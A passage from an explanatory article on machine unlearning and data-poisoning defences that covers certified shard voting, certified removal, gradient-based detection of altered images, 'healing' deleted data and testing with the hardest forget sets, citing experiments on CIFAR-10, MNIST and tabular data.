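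*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this reasoning into a certificate for each prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's content, so deleting one example never moves another. The method also fixes the random seed and data order for each shard. Without these precautions, retraining could change votes in shards that lost no data. SISA can prevent this more simply by keeping the existing models for unaffected shards.

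The certificates also cover inserted examples. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the correct prediction against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, 20 on a set of German traffic signs, and nine on CIFAR-10. Nine is less than 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the guarantee covers attacks that use a handful of images but not most of the published ones. An attack may need many more deletions than the certificate covers, because the certificate is calculated for the worst case, in which every deletion flips a vote.

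The number of shards limits how many deletions the guarantee can cover. With five shards, even a unanimous vote is safe against only two deletions, so the high success rates of attacks on SISA don't contradict the theory. To guarantee a CIFAR-10 prediction against 200 deletions, the scale of the removals tested by Ilyas and colleagues, a service would need at least 401 shards of about 125 images each, and all the models would have to agree. Models trained on so few images would be much less accurate.

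Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, measured this loss on six datasets of records such as house sales and emails. The highest share of predictions that their ensembles could certify was up to 28 per cent lower with the largest number of shards they tried than with training on all the data. Image classifiers can recover some of the loss by using features learned from other data or altered copies of the training images, but these options are less available for records in tables.

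Voting also extends to models that predict numbers. The service takes the median of their predictions instead of the most common label, and the certificate guarantees that the median stays within a chosen range. A bank could use this to guarantee that a few deletions won't push an applicant's interest rate above a certain level.

Their other improvement applies only to deletions. The basic certificate assumes that one deletion is always enough to flip a model's vote, but many models are more stable. To check this, the developer trains one model on the full shard, then one more for each example, with that example left out. If all these models give the same prediction, no single deletion can change the vote. If every model in the majority passes this test in the 31–12 example, the attacker needs at least two deletions for each of ten models, so the prediction is safe against 19 deletions instead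 of nine.

The stronger guarantee takes far more computation. A shard of 1,000 examples requires 1,000 extra models to check each single deletion, and another 499,500 to check each pair. Hammoudeh and Lowd checked only single deletions and used models that are quick to train. With their best method, whose models shared some training data, half of the predictions on two small datasets were safe even if an attacker deleted 1 per cent of the training examples, or about 26 of the 2,600 in each training set. One dataset contained house prices and the other life expectancies, and a prediction counted as safe if it stayed within 15 per cent of the true price or three years of the true life expectancy.

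According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), shard voting may be close to the best possible defence against poisoning. The conjecture is that if accurate prediction requires $n$ clean examples, a model trained on $N$ examples can withstand only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Splitting the data into shards of about $n$ examples reaches this limit to within a constant factor if each shard's model learns as efficiently as possible. The conjecture isn't proved in general. It also assumes an attacker who can insert data, so stronger guarantees might be possible against one who can only delete it.

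### Why faithful deletion doesn't prevent harm

The definition of certified removal resembles that of differential privacy, which compares models trained with and without an example. Certified removal instead compares the updated model with one retrained without the example, so it does not limit how far either can differ from the original model.

Suppose an attacker's deletions would cause 75 per cent of retrained models to reject the loan applicant. If the service uses certified removal with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ for the whole forget set, the probability that the updated model rejects her must be between 72 and 77 per cent. A stricter certificate would make the service reproduce the attacker's intended result more closely.

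Certified removal protects against damage from a bad update, such as the collapse of the digit classifier that Jasiorski and colleagues tested. If retraining almost never produces such a collapse, a certified update almost never does either. However, Guo and colleagues designed their method for linear models with convex losses.

Bank customers and other people who depend on a model need both kinds of protection. A service could provide both by using exact unlearning on an ensemble with many shards. Exact unlearning would make the deletions complete, and the certificates would show which predictions those deletions couldn't have changed.

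### Finding and removing the damage afterwards

In their study of altered images, Qian and colleagues proposed a defence for services that have already accepted malicious changes. An altered example can push the model towards a wrong answer only if its gradient resembles that of the target input with the wrong label, which tends to make the example stand out from others in its class. The defence therefore compares the gradients within each class, uses the most central examples as reference points, and unlearns the examples whose gradients differ too much from them.

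The researchers tested SISA on CIFAR-10, and they tested the first-order update on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The table shows results for different shares of altered training images.

| Method and share altered | Attack success: before / after defence | Test accuracy: before / after defence |
|---|---|---|
| SISA, 4% | 52.5% / 0% | 62.9% / 74.2% |
| SISA, 6% | 75.0% / 5.0% | 62.4% / 73.2% |
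| SISA, 10% | 97.5% / 2.5% | 61.2% / 71.1% |
| First-order update, 4% | 65.0% / 0% | 88.6% / 82.7% |
| First-order update, 6% | 77.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 82.4% |
| First-order update, 10% | 100% / 0% | 79.1% / 80.5% |

The defence stopped nearly all of the attacks. Qian and colleagues write that it preserves accuracy, but for the first-order update it did so only when the attacker had altered many images. With 4 or 6 per cent altered, accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

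These tests don't cover the deletion of genuine examples, and the method would probably not work against it. The method looks for suspicious examples in the data that remain after the service has carried out the requests, so it can find an altered copy but not an example that has been deleted.

Jasiorski and colleagues (2025) proposed "healing" the model by replacing deleted examples with similar ones. The service sets aside spare examples before training. When someone deletes an example, the service trains the model on the most similar spare. In a more demanding version, every important training example has a "twin" in reserve.

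In one test, researchers kept 30 per cent of the data in reserve, unlearned 25 images and then trained the damaged models further. On CIFAR-10, the influence update lowered accuracy to 80.3 per cent. One more pass through the data, including the reserve, raised it to 91.0 per cent, about the same as retraining from scratch. The Fisher update lowered accuracy to 66.8 per cent, and three passes raised it to 91.4 per cent.

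Much of this recovery came from the extra training rather than the spares. In two of the six cases with longer training, using only the remaining data gave the best result. In the hardest case, the influence update had reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 11.7 per cent. Five passes with the best choice of similar spares raised it to 87.7 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for randomly chosen spares and 98.7 per cent for retraining from scratch.

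The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether healing can restore a single prediction. In principle, if the bank had spare files from borrowers much like the ten who left, adding those files would raise the applicant's score again. But holding back 30 per cent of the data makes the original model less accurate, and rare examples, which often have the most influence, are the least likely to have a close match. Jasiorski and colleagues describe their method as a starting point rather than a complete defence.

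### Testing with the hardest forget sets

Most researchers test unlearning methods by deleting random examples, which is a poor guide to how the methods handle carefully chosen deletions. *Challenging Forgets* makes the test tougher by searching for the examples whose influence is hardest to remove, which turn out to be typical and redundant. A ResNet-18 retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 misclassified about 5 per cent of the deleted images. When the hardest tenth was deleted instead, the retrained network classified every deleted image correctly, because it could learn the same things from the remaining images.

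The table compares test accuracy after random deletions and after the hardest ones. Boundary expanding and boundary shrinking are approximate methods that give the deleted examples new labels.

| Method | Random tenth deleted | Hardest tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Boundary expanding | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| Boundary shrinking | 87.5% | 72.1% |

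The last two methods looked reasonable with random deletions but lost about 16 percentage points with the hardest set. Giving typical images the wrong label contradicts what the network has learned from thousands of similar ones, so the update does much more damage than it should. A service could use this test to reject fragile methods before an attacker finds them.

The test doesn't identify which deletions would do the most harm under retraining, because the retraining results show that the examples hardest to forget are among the least damaging to lose. The examples most damaging to lose for a given prediction are those with no substitute, such as the four young children in Koh and Liang's hospital data. To find them, a service would have to search as an attacker would, by ranking the examples for important predictions, removing the top ones and retraining. Yang and colleagues' algorithms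 already produce such rankings for logistic regression.
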